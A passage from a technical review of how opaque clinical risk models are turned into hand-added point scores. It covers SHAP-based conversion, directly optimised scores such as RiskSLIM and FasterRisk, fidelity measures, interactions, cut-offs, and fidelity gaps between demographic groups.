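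Meirman and colleagues use XGBoost to build the source model and write that their method "ensures high fidelity to the underlying XGBoost predictions". They report AUROCs, a similar ranking measure for survival data, and running times, but not how closely the point scores agree with those predictions. They concede that SHAP's sums may miss complex interactions. They also note that one can rebuild the points from the SHAP values of a subgroup, such as younger people, without retraining the model. Printing a separate table for each subgroup would restore some interactions, much as the 2001 cholesterol guidelines did with their columns for each decade of age.

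In *An innovative artificial intelligence-based method to compress complex models*, Kassem, Sperti and colleagues (2024), a group led from Turin's Politecnico, describe NEAR, which fits a formula to each feature's plot of SHAP values instead of dividing the feature into bands. It chooses each formula from a library of straight lines, polynomials and other curves. To score a patient, it reads one contribution off each curve, adds them to the average output and converts the sum into a probability. Because the result is a set of equations, scoring takes a computer or slow work with a calculator.

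NEAR was tested on three models that predict death after a heart attack or unstable angina. On test patients, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.83 for one model and stayed at 0.84 and 0.82 for the other two. NEAR loses much less AUROC than Uni-ACS did, perhaps because it uses neither banding nor rounding, although the data also differ. It averages away the scatter around each curve but reports an error margin for the result. For an 81-year-old woman, it gives a risk of 32%, with an error margin from 18% to 46%.

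NEAR assumes that features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of patients, and Kassem and colleagues list this as a limitation. They compare each model with its simplified version on accuracy, AUROC and similar measures, and for one model they also compare the error rates. That model correctly classified 81.4% of the survivors, and NEAR 81.1%. Depending on how much their mistakes overlap, the two could disagree about almost no survivors or as many as about 37%. For another model, NEAR raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.86. A doctor would welcome the improvement, but it means that NEAR classified at least 4 patients in 100 differently from the model.

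### Points from importance

Some clinical papers base the points on each feature's overall importance to the model, a shortcut that changes what the points mean. *Machine learning-based risk prediction for invasive pulmonary aspergillosis* turns a random forest into a score from 0 to 9 for a fungal lung infection. Its points are proportional to each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, the usual measure of overall importance. It gives 3 points for finding the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, 2 for poor oxygen levels and 1 each for four other features.

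Importance is different from effect. Suppose a fact adds $\beta$ to the model's output whenever it is present, with no interactions, and a share $p$ of patients has it. Its SHAP value is $\beta(1-p)$ for patients who have the fact and $-\beta p$ for those who don't, so the mean absolute value is

$$2\beta p(1-p)$$

A fact that half of all patients have gets $0.5\beta$, while a fact with the same effect that a tenth of patients have gets $0.18\beta$, so the common fact would get nearly three times as many points. Uni-ACS avoids this problem because the difference between its two band averages is $\beta$ however common the fact is. Absolute values also lose the sign, so someone has to determine separately whether each fact raises or lowers the risk.

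*Early identification of high-risk individuals for mortality after lung transplantation* uses the same kind of weights, multiplies them by the patient's feature values and compares the resulting score with patients' outcomes. Other scores also use information from outside the model. *An interpretable LightGBM model for predicting coronary heart disease* starts from SHAP values, then adjusts the weights to suit clinical experts and existing tools such as Framingham. *Predicting early neurological deterioration in acute branch atheromatous disease without reperfusion therapy* chooses cut-offs partly by how well each variable alone predicted patients' outcomes, and rounds them to numbers that doctors can remember. These changes may well improve the clinical score, but they make it a less accurate description of the model.

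### Who measured agreement with the model

Two recent clinical papers did compare the point score with the model it came from. In *A machine learning–based triage system for systemic EBV-positive T/NK cell lymphoproliferative diseases*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of survival model on 94 patients with rare, often fatal blood diseases and averaged them. They then derived a seven-item score by dividing the mean SHAP value in each band by 0.25 and rounding. A fixed divisor avoids the inflated points that Uni-ACS can produce. The score and the averaged model use the same seven features, and the rank correlation between their outputs was 0.963. The correlation may be lower for new patients if it was calculated on the same 94 patients whose SHAP values determined the points. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how many patients the score would place in a different risk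 group from the model.

*Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED* concerns people with implanted heart devices. It uses knowledge distillation to train a ten-variable logistic formula to imitate a deep learning model. The formula's coefficients have six decimal places, so it isn't a points table.

| Work | Result of the conversion | Measured against outcomes | Measured against the source model |
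| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues (Uni-ACS) | Points | AUROC falls by 2.4% to 25.0% | Plots of single features |
| Meirman and colleagues (SHAPoint) | Points | AUROC 0.799 → 0.784 | Nothing |
| Kassem and colleagues (NEAR) | Sum of curves | AUROC nearly unchanged | Nothing patient by patient |
| Guan and colleagues | Points | Survival in two risk groups | Rank correlation 0.963 |
| *Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED* | Decimal formula | AUROC 0.891 → 0.882 | Correlation 0.909, mean absolute error 0.116 |

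In the last row, the formula's AUROC is only 0.009 lower than the deep model's. But its predicted probability differs from the deep model's by 11.6 percentage points on average (final column), which could easily move a patient across a treatment threshold.

Researchers elsewhere measure fidelity more routinely. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), which studies a language model that marks school essays, makes fidelity a condition for interpreting a surrogate. It reports that its surrogates reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the model's marks. In finance, *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) simplifies an equation that multiplies features raised to various powers. It rescales the powers so that the largest becomes 5 points, which turns 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 into 5, 3 and 1, and then checks how well the simplified score preserves the equation's ranking. *Petal-X*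 (2024) suggests a benchmark for adequate fidelity, the printed charts for the European risk equation SCORE2. Its linear surrogates ranked patients slightly more like the equation than the charts did.

An overseer who wants fidelity to the model can set the points without SHAP. Once the bands are fixed, the overseer can run a set of patients through the model and fit one weight per band to the model's log-odds by least squares. This takes one query per patient, whereas Kernel SHAP needs many. No other set of band weights, including averaged SHAP values, has a smaller squared error on those patients. The overseer can then divide and round the weights as the Framingham statisticians did, and measure the finished table's fidelity on new patients.

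## Training a point score directly on outcomes

The main alternative to a surrogate is a point score that replaces the opaque model, so fidelity to that model no longer matters. Computer scientists have worked for years on training such scores directly on patient outcomes.

### Searching over whole numbers

Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed two of the best-known methods, SLIM and RiskSLIM. As *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* sets it out, RiskSLIM looks for the points $\lambda$ that minimise

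$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,\lambda\cdot x_i}\right) + C_0\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_0$$

Here $x_i$ lists the facts about patient $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the event and −1 if not, and $\lVert\lambda\rVert_0$ is the number of facts with nonzero point values. Each point value must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5.

The first term, the logistic loss, depends on the predicted probability of what happened. A patient who had the event adds 0.22 to the sum if the predicted risk was 80%, and 1.61 if it was 20%. The second term adds a fixed penalty, $C_0$, for each fact used. With $C_0 = 0.01$, a fact gets a row in the table only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01. In SLIM, the first term is instead the share of patients misclassified, so its tables do well at a single cut-off and give no risk estimates.

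With 20 candidate facts and 11 possible values for each, there are about $7 \times 10^{20}$ tables, too many to check one by one. RiskSLIM divides them into regions, calculates the lowest value the formula could take in each, and discards every region that can't beat the best table found so far. Once no region is left, the best table found is provably the best of all. On simulated data with 20 facts and 50,000 cases, the search came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached it in just under four hours.

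The proof covers only the training data, but it is still useful. If a RiskSLIM score predicts badly on that data, its developer knows that no table that short could do better, whereas the developer of a score made by rounding can't rule out that the rounding was at fault.

Developers can also add their own requirements to the search, such as at most three age cut-offs. Shiina and colleagues limit the number of questions instead of the number of rows, because a user who has asked a patient's age can use four age bands as easily as one.

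### Why rounding afterwards can be worse

Suppose a regression gives three facts a coefficient of 1.4 each. Rounding them separately gives 1 point each, so a patient with all three gets 3 points instead of 4.2. Rounding one of them up to 2 would bring that patient to 4, but would overstate the risk of patients who have only that fact. The better choice depends on how many patients of each kind there are, but ordinary rounding doesn't use those counts.

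*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three inputs drop out of the score, and the first gets the same weight as the third. The model was already damaged before rounding, because the usual way to limit the number of inputs in a regression, a penalty on the size of the coefficients, also shrinks the coefficients that remain.

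Multiplying all the coefficients by a constant before rounding helps, as it did for the Framingham statisticians, but someone has to choose the constant. RiskSLIM in its basic form has none. Each point adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a fact that raises the odds by 30% must be either left out or badly overstated. FasterRisk adds a multiplier, $m$:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{total}+w_0)/m}}$$

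where $w_0$ is a whole-number constant. One point now stands for $1/m$ of log-odds, just as it stood for $B$ in the Framingham recipe.

FasterRisk first builds a short model with decimal coefficients, adding one fact at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then collects other models that fit nearly as well but use different facts. For each model, it tries a range of multipliers and rounds the coefficients one at a time, up or down, to keep the loss low. This takes minutes on a laptop, whereas RiskSLIM's running time can grow exponentially with the number of facts. However, FasterRisk can't prove that its table is the best.

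*AutoScore* (2020) is closer to an automated version of the Framingham method. It ranks the variables with a random forest, cuts the top ones into at most five bands each, fits a logistic regression, divides the coefficients by the smallest one and rounds. Its example score predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients from nine variables, with totals from 0 to 162. An 80-year-old with a pulse of 100, 24 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 95, oxygen saturation of 93%, a blood urea nitrogen of 40, a lactate of 3 and otherwise normal readings gets 22 + 8 + 12 + 8 + 4 + 19 + 8 = 81 points. Most people can do that sum, but few would do it in their heads. Someone also has to average the vital signs and blood tests over the first day before scoring them.

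### New methods in 2026

At the other extreme, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which gives every rule exactly one point. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) proposes rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without seeing any patient's record. Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data and rejects those that predict too poorly or overlap too much with rules already kept. A second language model removes medically implausible rules, a third assembles a short checklist, and code picks the cut-off.

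Their example identifies people with cystic fibrosis who are at high risk of dying. FEV1 is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, here as a percentage of the predicted value:

| Rule | Points |
| --- | --- |
| FEV1 at least 15% below the best of the last five years | 1 |
| FEV1 of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 of 30% or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home | 1 |
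| High risk | 2 or more |

A patient with an FEV1 of 28% meets both the second and third rules, which is enough to be classed as high risk. So the checklist has unequal weights, because it can count the same measurement twice. Some of the arithmetic is also done within the rules, since the first one requires five years of records and a percentage.

Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore's average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.72 for both AutoScore and logistic regression. When a language model wrote the checklist alone, without the tests on patient data, the average fell to 0.59. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say that AgentScore outperforms existing score-generation methods, but that comparison excludes AutoScore, which they group separately because its points are larger and unequal. AutoScore matched logistic regression, which suggests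 that rounding does little harm when points can be large, so RiskSLIM's careful search is most valuable when they must be small.

Eighteen clinicians also compared AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's tables, assuming equal accuracy, and judged the checklist easier to apply in 71% of the comparisons. Nobody measured whether they applied it more accurately. The lay summary of *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* says the scores need further testing before clinical use.

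In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) change how the opaque model is trained. Uni-ACS extracts a table from a finished gradient boosting model, whose trees may combine several facts. Georgantas and Richiardi instead limit each tree to one yes-or-no test of one fact, such as whether the patient is 60 or over. The algorithm adds hundreds of these trees, each making a small correction, and often repeats the same test many times. Summing the corrections for each test gives a points table with no conversion step.

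The tables are short, averaging 17.0 rules on classification tasks compared with 41.4 for AutoScore. The published example, for heart failure, uses fractional point values, such as 1.1 for smoking and 1.6 for age 70 or over. Multiplying all the values by ten would make them whole numbers, but not very small ones.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, keep the whole-number search but change what it optimises. Net benefit at a treatment threshold $p$ is

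$$\frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of patients whom the score flags correctly and wrongly, out of $N$. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag. A score that correctly flags 60 patients in 1,000 and wrongly flags 180 has a net benefit of 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, the same as finding 40 with no false alarms. Chi and Birbil maximise a weighted sum of this quantity over several thresholds, minus the usual price per fact. They prove, for versions of both measures calculated at fixed thresholds, that a high net benefit guarantees a reasonably high AUROC, while a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high net benefit.

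### How much accuracy a points table gives up

*AutoScore* reports results that separate two causes of lost accuracy. On the intensive care records, a random forest with all 24 variables had an AUROC of 0.809. A random forest with only the nine variables in the points table had 0.785, and the table itself had 0.780. Dropping 15 variables therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.024, and turning the other nine into points lowered it by only another 0.005.

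Georgantas and Richiardi gave their method and XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, the same variables. Their tables scored 0.003 to 0.025 lower than XGBoost on the four classification tasks. One task seems to use the same public heart disease records as SHAPoint, and the directly trained table scored 0.786 on it, almost the same as SHAPoint's extracted table at 0.784.

The largest comparison, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), used 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven campuses to test six systems that warn ward staff when a patient is getting worse. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a British points table for vital signs. Three were proprietary AI systems: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The outcome was death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within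 24 hours.

| Task | Points table | Opaque model | Loss | Same variables? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission (*AutoScore*) | 0.780 | 0.809 | 0.029 | No |
| The same, nine variables | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.005 | Yes |
| UK Biobank (Georgantas and Richiardi) | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.013 | Yes |
| Heart disease (Georgantas and Richiardi) | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.015 | Yes |
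| Diabetes (Georgantas and Richiardi) | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Home-equity credit (Georgantas and Richiardi) | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Deterioration on wards, NEWS and eCART (Edelson and colleagues) | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.066 | No |

NEWS did slightly better than the Rothman Index (0.828) and clearly better than Epic's index (0.808), so two of the three AI systems gave no advantage in AUROC over a table that a nurse can add up. The third, eCART, gave a large advantage. With both systems set to a similar sensitivity, eCART raised alerts for 73,761 patients and caught 13,989 deteriorations, while NEWS raised alerts for 115,301 patients and caught 14,055. Replacing eCART with NEWS would have meant checking 41,540 more patients to catch 66 more deteriorations, although NEWS also gave a longer warning at these settings (a median of 31 hours compared with 22).

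Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its handling of interactions and missing values and to its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends over time. Judging by the AutoScore figures, the inputs seem to matter more than the handling of interactions and missing values. An expert panel designed NEWS, so a point table trained on outcomes might have done better. But software calculated NEWS for this study, which avoided the mistakes nurses make when they calculate it.

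The study has a conflict of interest. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Edelson helped develop the system. These ties gave the researchers a stake in eCART's success and in the failure of its two competitors. Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies that Edelson and colleagues cite, though those studies defined deterioration differently.

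### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that a hospital has no good reason to keep an opaque model and use a simple score to explain it. If the score matches the model, the hospital should use the score instead. If it doesn't, the score misdescribes the model and will mislead anyone who relies on it as an explanation.

The first half is often realistic. Vidal and Ferry describe the "Rashomon effect", in which many models predict about equally well on the same task. When there are many good models, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. RiskSLIM can test this for a given set of facts and table size. If the provably best table it finds still predicts badly, no good table exists within those limits.

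A point score can be as accurate as a model yet give individual patients different risks. FasterRisk used the same biopsy data to produce two point tables that predict whether a breast lesion is cancerous, with AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test patients. For a 62-year-old with an oval lesion whose edge is neither well defined nor spiky, the first table gives 1 point and a risk of 42%, while the second gives 4 points and a risk of 58%. Real warning systems differ in the same way. The Rothman Index and NEWS have almost identical AUROCs, but at the settings above, the Rothman Index raised alerts for 39,014 fewer patients and missed 2,250 more deteriorations. Equal accuracy can therefore justify replacing a model with a score, but not using the score to check the model's outputs.

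Contrary to the second half of the dilemma, a surrogate can be useful even if it doesn't always match the model. A surrogate whose output differs from the model's for 5 patients in 100 does misdescribe the model, but an overseer who knows that error rate can still treat a disagreement between the two as a reason to look more closely, provided that nobody presents the surrogate as the model's actual reasoning.

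### When replacement isn't an option

One reply to Rudin is that the opaque model is already in use or belongs to someone else. Both are true of Epic's index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that hundreds of hospitals use it, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic has not made details of its structure or parameters public. The reply is weak for the hospitals, because they could switch to NEWS, and Edelson and colleagues' results suggest that this would improve their warnings.

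The case for a surrogate is much stronger for a regulator, or for the lawyer of a patient whom the system failed to flag last year. They need to know what the model did, and replacing it now won't tell them. They may not need Epic's cooperation to build a surrogate. Edelson and colleagues worked from the index's scores in the hospitals' own records, and a surrogate could be trained on the same kind of data.

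Another reply is that some opaque models read images or free text, which have no ready-made rows for a points table. A person can sometimes supply the rows, as in the breast lesion tables above, where someone first describes the lesion's shape and edge in words. Where nobody can name the features that matter, a hospital can't build a points table to replace the model or a faithful one to imitate it, because both would need those features as rows. This is a good reason to keep the opaque model, but it doesn't support imitating the model with a points table.

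The strongest reply is that the opaque model may be more accurate where it matters, as eCART was. It spared staff 41,540 alerts while catching almost as many deteriorations, which is a good reason to keep a model that nobody can add up by hand. That advantage also makes the model harder to imitate. Suppose the best table that fits on a page had an AUROC of 0.85 on these patients. eCART's is 0.895, so if we paired each patient who deteriorated with each who didn't, the two models would rank at least 4.5% of the pairs differently. Training the table on eCART's outputs instead of on outcomes could not remove that disagreement.

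## Where the score and the model disagree

A difference in AUROC gives only a minimum for how much a score and a model disagree. To find the actual amount, an overseer has to run both on the same patients and compare their answers for each patient. How closely the two appear to match depends on what the overseer counts.

### Three surrogates with 95% fidelity

Imagine a model that flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high risk. A surrogate that flags nobody agrees with the model about the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, although it is useless. Its kappa is 0:

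$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 0$$

Two very different surrogates have the same fidelity:

| Surrogate | Model's flags it matches | Extra flags | Fidelity | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| C | 50 of 50 | 50 | 95% | 0.64 |

Surrogate B misses half of the patients the model flags. C misses none but flags 50 patients the model doesn't. Neither fidelity nor kappa shows which kind of mistake a surrogate makes, so a developer should publish all four counts: patients flagged by both, by neither, by the model only and by the surrogate only.

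For outputs that are numbers, such as risks, the usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. If $f$ is the model and $g$ the surrogate,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f(x)-g(x))^2}{\text{variance of } f(x)}$$

When a surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.92, the typical gap between its output and the model's is $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 28%, of the standard deviation of the model's output. The part it misses can also matter more than its size suggests. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, so the network's advantage over a linear model was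 in the 8% of the variance in its predictions that the surrogate missed.

### Equal AUROC, different patients

Equal AUROCs are even weaker evidence of agreement. Take four patients, of whom A and B later have a stroke and C and D don't. Two models rank them from highest to lowest risk:

| Rank | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | D | C |

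There are four ways to pair a patient who had a stroke with one who didn't, and each model ranks three of those pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But if each model flags its top two patients, the first flags A and C and the second flags B and D, so they disagree about all four patients.

Real models rarely differ that much, but the differences are still large enough to matter. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84. Two of those were logistic regressions, one plain and one "ridge", which penalises large coefficients during fitting. At a cut-off of 2% risk, the ridge model flagged every patient. The plain model caught 98% of the clots and cleared 31% of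 the patients without one. That works out to about 1,550 patients below the cut-off, so the two models classified about a quarter of the patients differently.

(The figures for the third model, a neural network, imply even more disagreement, but they look doubtful. About 5% of the patients it put below 2% had a clot, which doesn't fit the good calibration that Yusufujiang and colleagues report for it.)

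For one patient, the plain regression predicted a risk of 1.1%, the neural network 1.2%, the ridge regression 2.8%, a fourth model 10% and a fifth 0%. Both regressions add up the same six facts, so interactions can't explain the difference between them. The ridge penalty pulls every prediction towards the average risk, which was 19% here, and none of the ridge model's predictions were below 2%. A higher cut-off for the ridge model would probably remove much of the disagreement, but other causes are harder to remove.

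### Interactions

Suppose a model flags patients who have exactly one of two conditions. It might learn this if patients with both are usually under treatment already. Let a score give $a$ points for the first condition and $b$ for the second, and flag a total of $t$ or more. To match the model in all four cases, the score would have to satisfy

$$0 < t, \qquad a \ge t, \qquad b \ge t, \qquad a + b < t$$

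The second and third conditions make $a+b$ at least $2t$, which is more than $t$ because $t$ is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of points works, and a score with a single cut-off can match at most three cases. With one point per condition and a cut-off of 1, it gets everyone right except patients who have both:

| Conditions | Model | Score | Share of patients, hospital 1 | Share of patients, hospital 2 |
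| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | No flag | No flag | 56% | 20% |
| First only | Flag | Flag | 24% | 30% |
| Second only | Flag | Flag | 14% | 20% |
| Both | No flag | Flag | 6% | 30% |

At the first hospital the score's fidelity is 94%, which looks respectable, but for patients with both conditions it is 0%.

Adding a third row that subtracts 2 points when both conditions are present would fix the table, and so would a rule that flags only a total of exactly 1. But the builder has to know about the interaction first, and with ten facts there are 45 pairs and 120 triples to check.

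More complicated models tend to be harder to copy. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested this with local surrogates, which imitate a network only around one case. As the networks gained layers, the fidelity of linear surrogates fell drastically, and that of decision trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. Matching a model with a global points table is harder, since the same points have to work for every patient.

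### Facts that aren't in the table

Meirman and colleagues built their example table from blood pressure, age and cholesterol, but the source model also used smoking status. Two people in the same three bands get the same total even if only one of them smokes, while the model can give them different predictions. Changing the points assigned to each band can't fix this.

The choice of rows and bands limits a points table's fidelity, and an overseer can calculate that limit before anyone chooses the points. The overseer first groups the test patients who have identical entries in every row. Any points table must flag everyone in a group or no one, so if the model flags 70 of a group's 100 patients, the table can match the model on at most 70. Adding up the larger number from each group, flagged or unflagged, and dividing by the total number of patients gives the highest fidelity that any table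 with those rows and bands could reach. If a table reaches 91% and the limit is 92%, it needs more rows or finer bands, but if the limit is 99%, the problem lies in the points or in an interaction between rows. The method needs large groups, because a group of one patient always counts as a perfect match.

Leaving a variable out of the score does less damage when it is correlated with one that the score includes. If the model uses kidney function and the score has only age, the score may still match the model well, because kidney function declines with age. It would fail for a young patient on dialysis. Comparing outputs alone won't reveal that age is standing in for kidney function. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that two models can make matching predictions while differing in how much importance they give to parts of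 the input.

### Cut-offs

A score's totals are whole numbers, so it can flag only certain shares of patients. Suppose 4% of patients have 7 points or more and 12% have 6 or more. If the model flags 8%, the score will flag at least 4 percentage points too few or too many, so its fidelity can't exceed 96% even if it ranks patients exactly as the model does. Larger point values make the steps smaller but are harder to add.

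Fidelity measured at one cut-off also doesn't apply to another. If a hospital lowers its alert threshold from a 10% risk to 5%, the score needs a new cut-off and its agreement with the model has to be tested again. Agreement may be lower, because disagreements cluster around the threshold and more patients may have risks near 5% than near 10%.

### New patients and new versions

At the second hospital in the table of conditions above, more patients have each condition and 30% have both. The score and the model are unchanged, but fidelity drops from 94% to 70%. Someone with only the first hospital's data could have foreseen this drop only by looking separately at patients with both conditions.

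A score can also stop matching the model when patients fall outside the range of the data used to build it. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only homes from the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of about 0.65 within that range and about the same for the richest tenth, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the same absolute error gives a lower $R^2$ in a group where the network's outputs vary less. Still, the average fit within the training range didn't show that the surrogate would do worse at only one end.

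The last band of each row in a points table has no upper limit, so every value in it gets the same points. In the table by Meirman and colleagues, systolic pressures of 135 and 220 both get 10 points, though the model may well give patients with those pressures different risks.

A score that matches a model well can stop matching when the model is retrained with different settings. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) trained 180 models on Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer, using four learning algorithms and, for each, 15 criteria for choosing the settings. Overall performance was similar, but the choice of criterion greatly affected individual patients' predicted risks. Many models agreed with the standard one on more than 70% of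 classifications, but that still leaves a lot of patients whose class could depend on how the settings were chosen.

If a surrogate matches the old version of the model for 95% of patients, and the new version matches the old one for 90%, the surrogate can match the new version for 85% to 95% of patients, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap.

### Images, heart tracings and free text

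Models that read images, heart tracings or free text don't start from a list of facts that could become rows in a points table. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 500 readings a second per lead consists of 60,000 voltages. A table could have a row for each voltage, but the rows would be meaningless. If the recording started a tenth of a second later, nearly every reading would be different, even though the heart was doing the same thing and a good model's output would barely change.

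Scoring a description of the tracing instead, as with the breast lesions, works only if the description includes what the model uses. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported a neural network that identifies people with atrial fibrillation from tracings of their normal heartbeats, with an AUROC of 0.87. A cardiologist would call the rhythm normal on all these tracings, so a row for rhythm would give every patient the same points. Rows for the length of each part of the heartbeat might recover some of the signal, but the network learned unnamed features from raw voltages.

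Some features in photographs of the retina do have names. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes a method that alters patches of the photograph, records how a model's confidence in concepts such as "blood vessels" changes, and fits a surrogate to those changes. Fidelity was generally higher when the concepts came from a program that outlines structures in the image than when they came from a model that links images to words, probably because blood vessels and the optic disc have definite locations in the image. Each surrogate is a collection of decision trees that covers a single image, so it is very different from a points table. Still, the results suggest that a points table would be most likely to work with structures that someone can point to.

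Words and phrases in free text can serve as rows in the table, but a row that gives points for "chest pain" also gives them to a patient whose notes contain "no chest pain". Adding a row that subtracts the points for "no chest pain" fixes that phrase but misses "denies any pain in the chest". A language model can handle all three phrases because it interprets each word in the context of the others, which is another case of interaction.

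### When a simple approximation exists at all

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a yes-or-no model has a simple approximation. They use decision trees built from a fixed set of simple questions, and measure complexity by depth, the largest number of questions that any patient has to answer. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

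1. For some population, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the model.
2. Some tree gets as close as one likes for any population, but no limit on depth, even one that depends on the accuracy required, holds for every population.
3. There is a fixed depth that is enough for every population and every level of accuracy short of perfection.

In their example, patients are points on a plane, with one blood test along each axis, and the model flags everyone inside a circle. If the tree can split only on the first test, it can't separate two patients who differ only in the second. This is case 1, and it is the same problem as a fact missing from a points table. If the tree can split along any straight line, it can match the model as closely as one likes, but it needs more lines the more tightly patients crowd around the edge of the circle. This is case 2. If no patient falls within a thin ring around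 the edge, a polygon with a fixed number of sides, all lying within the ring, separates the two classes perfectly. This is case 3.

The surprise is that there is nothing between the second and third cases. One might expect some models to need, say, one more question each time the permitted error halves. Bressan and colleagues show that if any such limit exists for every population, a constant depth is enough. The core of the proof is a voting argument. If trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than a coin toss, whatever the population, then a majority vote among a fixed number of them can match the model, and someone can chain the voters together into one deeper tree. (This holds if the set of questions isn't too rich, in a technical sense. Otherwise the depth may grow, but only with the logarithm of the accuracy.)

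The theorem is encouraging for points tables. Comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off is the same as asking which side of a line a patient falls on, so each question in the tree could itself be a points table. No single table can reproduce the model that flags patients with exactly one of two conditions, but a tree can do so by asking whether the same total is at least 1 and whether it is at least 2. The ring suggests another remedy: let the score return "too close to call" near the threshold, and count only the remaining patients.

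The theorem doesn't guarantee a short table, though. A model based on 20 yes-or-no facts always belongs to case 3, because a tree can test all 20, but that tree may have more than a million branches. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how to find a good tree or how much data that would take.

### Worse copies for some groups

A score's fidelity to its model can differ between groups of people. The points table in the 2001 cholesterol guidelines, for example, matched its model more closely for some age groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for similar gaps between sexes and racial groups.

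They used four sets of records and trained two opaque models on each, a logistic regression and a neural network. They imitated each model with two kinds of local explanation and two kinds of global surrogate, a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model. The additive model is the closer relative of a points table, since it adds up one curve per feature. Half of each dataset went to training the opaque model and 30% to fitting the surrogates. A further 10% served for tuning and the last 10% for testing. They repeated everything five times. For the neural networks, the group with the worst fidelity fell below the average by this many percentage points:

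| Prediction | People | Groups | Additive model | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Income over $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

These figures may understate the medical gap because they count yes-or-no agreement, which is easy to achieve when most patients survive. When Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by AUROC instead, a tree that imitated the logistic regression showed a gap between the sexes of up to 8.1 points in intensive care. The model's own AUROC differed between the sexes by only 3.6 points. But AUROC becomes unstable when a model predicts few deaths and may overstate the fidelity gap, so the true size may lie between the two measures.

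The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and giving every group equal weight in the surrogate's training data did not reliably help. For intensive care, choosing ten features that reveal little about a patient's sex cut the yes-or-no gaps to 0.6 points or less. This is consistent with the two-hospital calculation, in which the same table did worse for the population where one combination of facts was more common. Men and women at a single hospital can also differ in how common such a combination is.

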